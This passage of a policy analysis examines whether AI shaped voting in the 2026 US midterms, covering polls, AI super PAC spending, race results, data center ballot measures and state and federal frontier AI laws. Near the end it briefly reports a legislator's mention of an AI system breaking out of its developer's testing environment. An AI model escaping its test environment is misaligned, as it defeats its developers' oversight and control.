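There is some evidence that voters connect data centers with higher electricity bills. Lundry cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Lundry also cites Consumer Reports, which found that about 80% of people who have lived in the same home for three years say their bill has gone up, and that one in five Americans have cut back on groceries to pay it. Democrats linked data centers to electricity bills in their campaigns. *An unexpected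 tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes anger over data centers in Pennsylvania, stemming from both utility costs and fears about jobs.

But AI can't be the cause of most of the concern about prices. Lundry notes that inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, well before the backlash against data centers began. Just before the midterms, inflation led jobs and the economy by 19 points. Fuel costs, storm damage and new power lines can also raise electricity bills, and people worried about groceries or rent may not be thinking about electricity.

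Pollsters could roughly estimate how many voters blame data centers for the cost of living by asking everyone who names that issue what they think caused it. If 40% of voters name it and one in ten of them blames data centers, that would be another 4% of voters, more than the share who named data centers directly. The answers would show only what voters believe, but politicians have to worry about those beliefs.

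An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could tell all participants that a utility plans to raise bills by $20 a month, and tell a random half that the reason is a new data center. If the second group were more likely to abandon a politician who had supported the project, AI would be adding to the anger about prices. Researchers could make a similar comparison with election results from places where bills rose equally, some because of data centers and others because of fuel costs. If the governing party lost as many votes in one group of places as in the other, voters were punishing it for the higher bills, whatever the cause.

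It is harder to tell how much of voters' concern about jobs is concern about AI. Xu and colleagues found that 47% of younger voters put jobs and the economy among their top five issues, compared with 27% of those over 65. Young people's fear of AI could explain this gap, but so could the fact that many people over 65 have retired. In Michigan, young union members told Mamo they worried about what AI would do to the careers they were just starting. Mamo also conceded that it is difficult to tell when automation caused a job loss, and a voter who has just lost her job may be no better able to tell. Even if automation was the cause, she might blame her employer, the president or foreign competition, and then tell a pollster that her top issue is the economy.

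AI may also affect votes through distrust of politicians. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, and 23% said the data centers themselves had. Some voters may see a data center that the town council approved over their objections mainly as an example of how little say they have.

### Will AI be the top issue in 2028?

McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, though he admits this probably sounds absurd to most Americans. He bases his prediction on how fast the technology is changing, citing two studies that found the capabilities of the leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, capabilities would double eight times between early 2026 and the 2028 election, increasing about 250-fold.

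McGuire expects changes of this size to affect people personally. They may lose their jobs, criminals may use AI to break into computer systems or make a dangerous virus, and the government may use it to monitor citizens through data it buys from brokers. More voters already view AI negatively (46%) than positively (26%). McGuire thinks today's near-absence of federal regulation can't survive the public pressure these effects would create.

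Sceptics can point to the 2026 election. Lundry, who spent the autumn tracking votes on data centers, concludes that it wasn't an AI election. Britschgi thinks the issue mattered, but reports that campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Even Herd doesn't expect AI to be among the public's top one or two concerns by the 2028 primaries.

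McGuire's own growth rate also weakens his argument. At one doubling every four months, models became 64 times more capable between the 2024 and 2026 elections. Over that period, the share of respondents naming AI as the top issue rose to about 3%, mostly because of data centers and electricity bills. Another 64-fold improvement by November 2028 would not necessarily have a larger effect.

McGuire's best answer is that voters don't respond to capability itself. He writes that AI has only recently begun to affect daily life, so most people may not have noticed the first 64-fold improvement but may lose their jobs because of the next. The disagreement is therefore largely about the labour market. Widespread layoffs that employers openly attribute to AI could prove him right even if technical progress slowed. If companies instead hire fewer people, there may be no single event for voters to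 react to.

The forecast also requires a very large shift in the polls. The share of voters naming AI in Pew's open-ended question would have to rise from 3% to 15% to match the cost of living, doubling about every ten months until the election. To reach 30%, it would have to double about every seven months. Issues can rise faster in a national emergency, as terrorism did in 2001, when it went to the top of Gallup's list within weeks.

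The most useful evidence will come from top-issue questions that keep the same wording. McGuire's forecast would be much more plausible if AI entered Gallup's list in 2027 and reached about 10% before the first primaries in early 2028, especially if people named AI or lost jobs rather than data centers. The increase would also have to last, since one frightening news story can raise concern about an issue for a month. The skeptics would seem right if AI were still below 5% at the end of 2027 despite much better models, or if interest in data centers faded once electricity bills stopped rising.

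A rise in the share of voters who call AI a crucial or major factor in their vote would be weak evidence about whether the forecast is right. At 75% in 2028, AI would only be about level with the war in Iran in 2026, which was far from the top issue.

Concern about jobs could also rise sharply while few people name AI. McGuire could then say that AI was the real issue, and the sceptics could answer that voters were angry about the economy, as usual. Pollsters could help settle this by asking people worried about jobs what they blame, ideally starting well before 2028 to give a baseline.

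The argument for electoral pressure does not depend on McGuire being right, because even if only a few percent of voters care strongly about AI, they can decide a close race.

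## What the 2026 midterm elections showed

The midterms were a poor test of whether AI affects votes, because Democrats won nearly everywhere. Three days after the vote, Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, counted 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats for the party, its biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Most Republicans in close races lost, whatever they or their opponents had said about AI.

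### The two super PAC networks

Leading the Future, a political network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It planned to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

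Public First started a few months later to counter it, and campaigns for stronger safeguards. It has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $20 million in February for a related nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the nonprofit couldn't spend the company's money on elections, a condition Anthropic set.

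The networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, and they differ most over preemption. A win for Leading the Future would therefore not have been a vote against all regulation.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' advertisements also mostly avoided AI. For example, an American Mission advertisement for the Texas Republican Chris Gober never mentioned the technology (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The networks' results are evidence of what money can do in an election, but only weak evidence of how voters feel about AI.

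### Why the published totals differ

The largest published total, $250 million, covers both cryptocurrency and AI super PACs. It comes from the writer Molly White, who tracks both industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million to crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This is consistent with the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Sataua takes from White's tracker, and it is probably the best figure for all AI super PACs together.

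The two networks account for most of that. Sledge found in federal records that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, according to a WIRED report cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That makes about $61 million, not counting Public First's autumn spending. Smaller groups, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent the rest.

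Rouhandeh (2026) reports in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that groups favouring the industry spent $29 million and AI-skeptic groups spent $21 million. Only $11 million of the skeptics' money went to supporting candidates. Public First spent more than $11 million on one candidate in New York, so Rouhandeh's count must leave out at least part of that race.

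Some totals describe money raised rather than money spent. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). By July, Citation Needed could trace only $75.8 million to the network's three super PACs, which had spent $24.7 million of it supporting or opposing candidates. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, covers a wider set of 17 PACs, which had raised over $237 million and spent $54 million by mid-June.

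Part of the gap in Leading the Future's figures may be money for Build American AI, a nonprofit in the same network. According to NOTUS, such a nonprofit can praise or attack a candidate's record on AI without reporting the advertisement to federal regulators, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for". It also doesn't have to name its donors. Actual spending was therefore probably higher than $79 million, but nobody outside these groups knows by how much.

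### New York's 12th District

The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a safe House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the race, which outside groups made the most expensive House primary of the year by spending over $40 million in all.

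Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so primary voters who wanted AI rules could choose either man. His loss is therefore not a clear victory for the industry. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, so the race doesn't show that the bigger budget wins.

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic who concluded that the network knew it hadn't caused the loss. The network may also have kept quiet because the victory would have been unpopular with Democrats.

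The race could still affect other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill might see the $8 million spent against Bores and decide that the bill isn't worth the trouble. But the legislator would also see the $15 million that went to defending him.

The same month, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his race for the Utah state Senate after defying a Republican White House that had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He responded to the pressure by making the super PACs' money a campaign theme. His win is limited evidence because it was a single state race.

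After New York, the networks mostly stayed out of close contests. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million and put most of its general election money into safe seats. The campaign finance observers Sledge interviewed think the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

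### The November contests

The table shows seven general election races in which at least one of the networks spent money, sometimes only in the primary. The amounts come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | most of $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with another group | none listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
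| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | none listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | none listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | none listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | none listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
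| Nebraska, Senate | none listed | about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of four. Democrats won all six races they contested (Ricketts's opponent was an independent). In Florida, where the networks opposed each other, Leading the Future supported the Democrat who won and Public First supported the Republican who lost. The candidates' parties were a better predictor of these results than which network supported them.

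**South Carolina.** Darline Graham joined the Senate in July after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the name. A group supporting Democrats attacked Graham over the industry's money, running an advertisement that said data centers were bankrolling her campaign. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024.

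This shift of about 22 points may not be specific to Graham, because Kansas moved almost as far. The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from a group that supports Democratic candidates, says the group's Kansas Senate candidate did 21 points better than the 2024 result, and AI groups spent only $81,000 there. In South Carolina's 1st District, however, the Democratic House candidate improved on 2024 by only 14.1 points. Graham may therefore have done worse than other Republicans in her state, either because of data centers or because she had been a senator for only a few months.

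The polls don't show a late collapse that needs a special explanation either. A *New York Times*/Siena poll in late October had the two candidates tied at 48%, and Andrews won by 4.4 points. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that the country as a whole voted slightly more than four points more Democratic than public information had suggested.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator, defeated the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. The widely reported $64 million spent to keep Brown out of the Senate was crypto money. AI-skeptic groups spent more against Husted than against anyone else. As lieutenant governor, he had welcomed data centers to the state, and Brown called him "the face of data centers". By then Husted had changed his position and sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers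 need, but it failed to pass.

The issue could plausibly have mattered in Ohio, where 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. But an average Democratic swing in 2026 would have been more than enough for Brown to win, since he lost his 2024 Senate race by less than four points while Trump won the state by eleven.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after campaigning for a moratorium on data centers until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing data center permits on September 21, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Voters may have thought he acted too late, or they might have voted him out anyway.

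The other Texas results make a single explanation look unlikely. The Democrat James Talarico won the Senate race against Ken Paxton, improving on the 2024 result by 25.5 points. Johnny Garcia gained 21.3 points in the 35th House District and Bobby Pulido gained 42.1 in the 15th. Pulido's fame as a Tejano singer might explain more of his extra 20 points than data centers do.

Manny Rutinel sponsored the first comprehensive state AI law, so his victory in Colorado's 8th District is the closest thing the safety camp has to a clear win. Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation, spent $977,000 supporting him in the primary. But the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, had won the seat by less than one point in 2024, and nearly any Democrat would have beaten him in 2026.

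In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed went further than any of these candidates. He called AI the most important issue of the election and proposed a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, but El-Sayed won. A candidate can evidently take such positions and still win a competitive state, at least in a very good year for Democrats.

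### Forty-one local votes

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against development in 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

The measures varied in strength. In Ohio, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Merchant (2026) notes in *A generative election* that voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data center companies that want tax breaks. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, and one in Nevada refused to open part of a valley to data centers. Several measures in Illinois and one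 in New Jersey were only advisory.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. The result doesn't necessarily show support for data centers, since a resident could dislike them and still think the review was a waste of time.

Other counts differ slightly. *Reason* found two exceptions among the 41. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports 47 measures, of which 44 passed, with 77% of the 265,967 votes favouring restrictions. That averages about 5,700 votes per measure, so these were mostly small places.

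They were also places where somebody had cared enough to put the question on the ballot, so we should expect more opposition there than elsewhere. Yet the 77% is close to the 76% of voters nationally who told exit pollsters they would oppose a data center in their community. People seem to vote on data centers much as they answer polls about them.

But a ballot measure shows only which side of an issue voters favor. Voters didn't have to rank data centers above abortion or prices, or vote against their usual party, so the measures don't show that the issue can change who wins an election for Congress.

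Piqua provides better evidence of electoral pressure. Meta plans a $1 billion data center in this city of 20,000 people, and residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Local politicians elsewhere can easily imagine the same happening to them. A senator has much less to fear from a recall like this, because most of her voters don't live near any one project and many will stay loyal to her party.

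### Reading the defeats

The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, and in 2026 the president was unpopular for many reasons besides AI. In a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Turning Point USA Bet On the Midterms and Lost* (2026), allies of the conservative group Turning Point blamed the war with Iran for its candidates' losses. They also pointed out that Republicans who ran without the group's support had lost by similar margins. The allies had an obvious interest in excusing the group, but their comparison is sensible, and claims about AI's effect on the election need a similar one.

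Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI boosters, based on the magazine's ratings of members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. It concludes that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, so readers can't compare the loss rates of boosters and other Republicans. If 190 of 220 House Republicans were boosters, for example, and 15 of the 220 lost at random, about 13 of the losers would be boosters.

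The Senate figures are even weaker. *Newsweek* says that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent," had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% figure is right only if it includes Graham, who had been in Congress too briefly to have a score. *Newsweek* counts Husted as one of the two boosters, although a few days earlier Rouhandeh had described his record on data centers as mixed.

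CBS News's state exit polls found large majorities against a local data center in every Senate battleground, so opposition alone can't explain which candidates won or why one state swung further than another. It could explain those results only if voters in some states cared more about the issue or saw a bigger difference between the candidates.

The Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point lead on data centers also leaves the cause of that lead unclear. The campaign group that released the poll said neither party had an edge on the issue in August, NJTODAY.NEWS reports. By November, battleground voters said by 56% to 20% that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. The Democrats' campaign may have caused the change, or people who had turned against Trump over the war or prices may have become more willing to believe bad things about him in general.

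### Safe seats and success rates

Super PACs can make themselves look powerful by supporting candidates who would win anyway. White writes that Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Critics can produce an equally misleading number by counting dollars. White calculates that crypto and AI super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But about $64 million of the $74.7 million was crypto's spending in Ohio, so we can learn very little about AI from the total.

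Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show whether the money changed any votes. Donors may also give to safe candidates for reasons other than influencing the election, such as rewarding friendly legislators or gaining access to them.

White thinks that crypto's influence in Congress depends largely on legislators' fear of its super PACs, and that Brown's victory has weakened this fear. The same may be true of the AI industry after the South Carolina race. A senator might avoid the industry's money because she doesn't want a nickname like Graham's, even if Graham would have lost anyway.

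### Did advertising about data centers work?

Democrats campaigned as if AI data centers would sway voters. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, counted $311 million of spending on advertisements that mentioned the data centers, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats paid for $234 million of this and Republicans for $71 million. Other totals are lower. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) gave its $173 million figure three days before the election, but the gap seems too large to come only from the final days. Different rules about which advertisements to include may explain part of it. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centers by late September.

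Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that these choices are evidence. It counted 136 races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that this one worked. The argument is reasonable, but the campaigns weren't as independent as it assumes. Democratic candidates share consultants and polling, and they copy each other. The message could also test well without doing better than one about food prices.

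The results point the other way. Reason cites an analysis of advertising data, posted on X the day after the election, which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Some candidates had started to drop the subject before the election.

If the advertisements did lose Democrats votes, that would cast doubt on the premise that AI can become a voting issue. But the finding has at least two other explanations. One is Britschgi's point that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. Abbott's halt on permits and Husted's bill fit this explanation, as does the $71 million Republicans spent, if much of it paid for criticism of data centers.

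The other explanation is that campaigns don't choose their subjects at random. In an invented example, a Democrat lost one district by 10 points in 2024, and a Democrat won another by 10. In 2026 both districts move 12 points towards the Democrats. The candidate in the first also advertises about data centers, which gains her one more point, so she wins by 3. The candidate in the second has an easy race, doesn't advertise about data centers and wins by 22. The candidate who advertised about data centers has a margin 19 points smaller, even though the advertisements helped her.

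An analyst could correct for this by comparing changes since 2024, which are 13 points in the first district and 12 in the second. But that may not be enough, because Republicans also spend more in close races, and their advertisements could easily cancel out a one-point gain. Candidate quality could instead produce a gain of that size, because parties often run their strongest candidates in the closest districts.

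### Comparisons that would isolate AI

Aronoff points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District as a sign that data centers mattered. That win is hard to interpret because Democrats did well even in Kansas, where they won a Senate seat. A better method is to compare the votes different Republicans received from the same voters on the same ballot, since the war, the president and the cost of living affect all of those candidates.

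Ohio would be a good place to try this. Suppose Husted's share of the vote in towns with a data center dispute was 4 points below that of the Republican candidate for state auditor, who has nothing to do with data centers. In similar towns without a dispute, it was 1 point below. The dispute would then have lowered his share by about 3 points in the affected towns, which could change the result of a close race if enough towns had disputes. The Republican candidate for governor would be a worse benchmark, because his Democratic opponent also campaigned against data centers.

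Similar towns are hard to find because developers look for cheap land and good power lines, and places with these may have been changing politically for other reasons. Researchers could compare places where a company announced a project shortly before the election with places where it announced one shortly afterwards. Developers had presumably judged both groups of places suitable, but only voters in the first group knew about the project when they voted.

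This method would miss any effect that was the same across the state, so its estimate would be a minimum. If data centers raised everyone's electricity bill in Ohio, voters in every town might have punished Husted equally, and comparing towns would not reveal this.

Campaigns could get a clearer answer by buying the same amount of advertising in every television market and randomly choosing which markets see a message about data centers and which see one about prices. Researchers did something similar in Texas in 2006, when Governor Rick Perry's campaign let them randomise where and when some of his advertisements ran. The advertisements had a large effect on voters' preferences, but it faded within about a week. If the effect of data center advertisements fades as quickly, good test results in September could disappear before the November election.

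None of these comparisons would show whether frontier AI itself influences how people vote, because a dispute over a data center also involves noise, water and electricity bills. Testing this would require candidates who are similar in most respects but disagree about rules for the most powerful models. A primary is the most promising place to find them, since party loyalty can't decide it. The primary in New York's 12th District could have been such a test if Lasher had opposed the kind of law that Bores wrote.

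## Whether public pressure reaches frontier development

Voters who want something done about AI mostly talk about electricity bills, jobs, children and what gets built near them, but rules for frontier models deal with other things. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, from state bills to the European Union's code of practice. All nine call for developers to assess what dangerous things a model could do, reduce the risks, and publish a document explaining how they do both. Many also call for incident reports, and a few require outside audits. None sets a maximum size for a training run.

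A rule about bills or children can still affect how companies develop models:

| What voters press about | Typical rule | Effect on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need | computing costs a little more |
| Local building | bans or pauses on data centers | construction stops, or moves |
| Children | liability when a chatbot harms a child | developers may train and test models differently |
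| Jobs | employers report layoffs caused by AI | almost none |

Concern about children is the most promising way for public pressure to reach frontier development. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a chatbot law is hard to separate from a law on development if it requires changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. A company that has to show a court how it tested for harm to teenagers also needs staff and procedures for testing, which it could use to look for other dangers. But testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't reveal whether the same model can help somebody make a virus.

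Public opinion can fail to shape rules for frontier AI, as it did with the off switch, which 86% of voters supported in the AI Policy Institute's poll. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. This is roughly what Culpepper's theory predicts for a technical detail that people support but don't follow.

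### Do data center limits slow frontier AI?

Anger at data centers could affect frontier development directly, because companies train and run their models there. The local measures that passed in November mostly cover small towns, but states can do much more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the next governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have a lot of data center construction, elected Democratic governors who took a hard line on it.

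It would be difficult to stop a single training run with local limits on data center size. Several Ohio towns now ban data centers above 25 megawatts. A run of 10²⁶ operations could finish in three months on 32,000 H100 chips, which would need about 45 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. A company could stay under the Ohio limit by using half as many chips for six months, or it could use a larger site that already exists.

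Construction limits matter more for a company's total computing power. Final training runs use only part of it, and the company needs the rest to serve customers and run experiments. If construction limits left a developer with 20% less research computing power than it would otherwise have had, its software progress would be about 10% slower under Tadepalli's model of research (0.8^0.45 ≈ 0.90), so a year's work would take about 13 months.

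Investors seem to think the new politics could cost the industry money. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report, attributes the fall partly to fears that Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubts that the spending on AI would pay off. Analysts still expect that spending to stay strong in 2027, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

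If states limited data center construction, some of it would move elsewhere. Three days after the election, Trump offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. American companies can also build abroad, as Casey Newton warned. State limits would therefore probably slow frontier development a little, mostly by making companies look for new sites. The limits wouldn't in themselves make development safer, because training a model in a different place doesn't change how it is tested.

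A national moratorium could do more as a bargaining tool. The one that Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders propose would give companies that wanted to build again a reason to accept review of their models before release. Leicht calls the proposal incoherent and puts its chances at basically nil.

### How three states passed frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Most of the duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The laws address catastrophes, which they define as dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The table draws on comparisons by CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum.

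| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | required | required | required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | optional | optional | required |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | no | yes |
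| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 exists because a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy pushback from the industry, then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" attempt to put the experts' recommendations into law. The California Legislature lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the bill's sponsors.

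KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups also wrote to Newsom in support of SB 53, arguing that children would be safer if social media had started out with similar guardrails. SB 53 has very little to do with children, so a popular cause added support for a frontier law.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's AI safety bill, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes friendly statements from Meta and OpenAI about the finished law. The companies had little to lose because the bill, according to Scott Wiener's office, turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties.

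New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was still debating whether to ban state AI laws. The first version required outside audits, which CSIS reports met fierce opposition. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed, developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. California legislators also added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. Most Americans want independent experts to test AI for safety, but neither state's final law requires outside audits.

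Illinois kept the audits, which Morrison Foerster says will start in 2028. At least one leading company had already decided it could accept laws like these. On June 2, 2026, while SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature, OpenAI proposed writing all three state laws into federal law and then preempting the states. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A company that hopes Congress will soon replace a state bill has less reason to fight it.

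None of the three cases shows much sign of electoral pressure. Advocates and legislators wrote the bills, companies objected to parts of them, and the governors signed what remained. CSIS finds that the strictest approaches failed and that the bills that became law mirrored what the industry already did. Broad public support for AI rules probably made signing easier, but Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill a year earlier despite that support.

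### The fight over preemption

Public opinion had a clearer effect on preemption, at least at the start. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban's supporters had already tried shortening it from ten years to five. The margin overstates senators' opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed.

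The ban failed because so many different people disliked it. Leicht's examples range from artists in Nashville to people on Steve Bannon's programme who fear an AI catastrophe. Republican governors also objected, partly to protect their own powers. Senators' fear of these groups and the voters behind them probably changed the outcome. Frontier safety benefited, though it was not the main issue. SB 53 became law three months later, and the ban would have blocked it or at least made it risky to enforce.

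Republican leaders tried that autumn to put preemption into the annual defence bill, then gave up. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Public opinion didn't prevent the order, perhaps because a president who can't run again has less to fear from voters than a senator does. The order didn't stop states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 the following spring.

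On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

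Several safety groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Leicht complains in *The Flood* that the campaign ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

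Other responses were milder. The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far, but thought Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Industry and labor groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Democrats were divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft.

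Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It preempts new state duties on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office's *ICYMI* describes how the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft because its preemption went too far, now backed the bill. Lori Trahan's office's *What They’re Saying* collects more praise, including from Encode and from Leicht, who called the bill "actually worth going for". (A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out the critics.)

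Voters didn't negotiate any of this, but the advertisers were threatening to involve them, and the sponsors moved in the direction the advertisers wanted. The sponsors had another reason to hurry. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin mentions that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

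The compromise would keep state laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, which voters care about, but displace the frontier safety laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names these three as the kind of law the preemption clause is aimed at. This would improve frontier safety only if the federal replacement is stronger and arrives on time. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants the state laws to stay in force until the replacement is ready.

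On paper, the replacement is much stronger. The biggest developers would have to give a licensed verifier access to their internal records at any time. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then 90 days at a time. No state law goes that far. But the president chooses the Secretary, so the power would have little effect under a president who didn't want to use it.

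The bill also uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, which is a weakness because efficiently trained models can fall below it. According to Trahan's summary, officials could raise this threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

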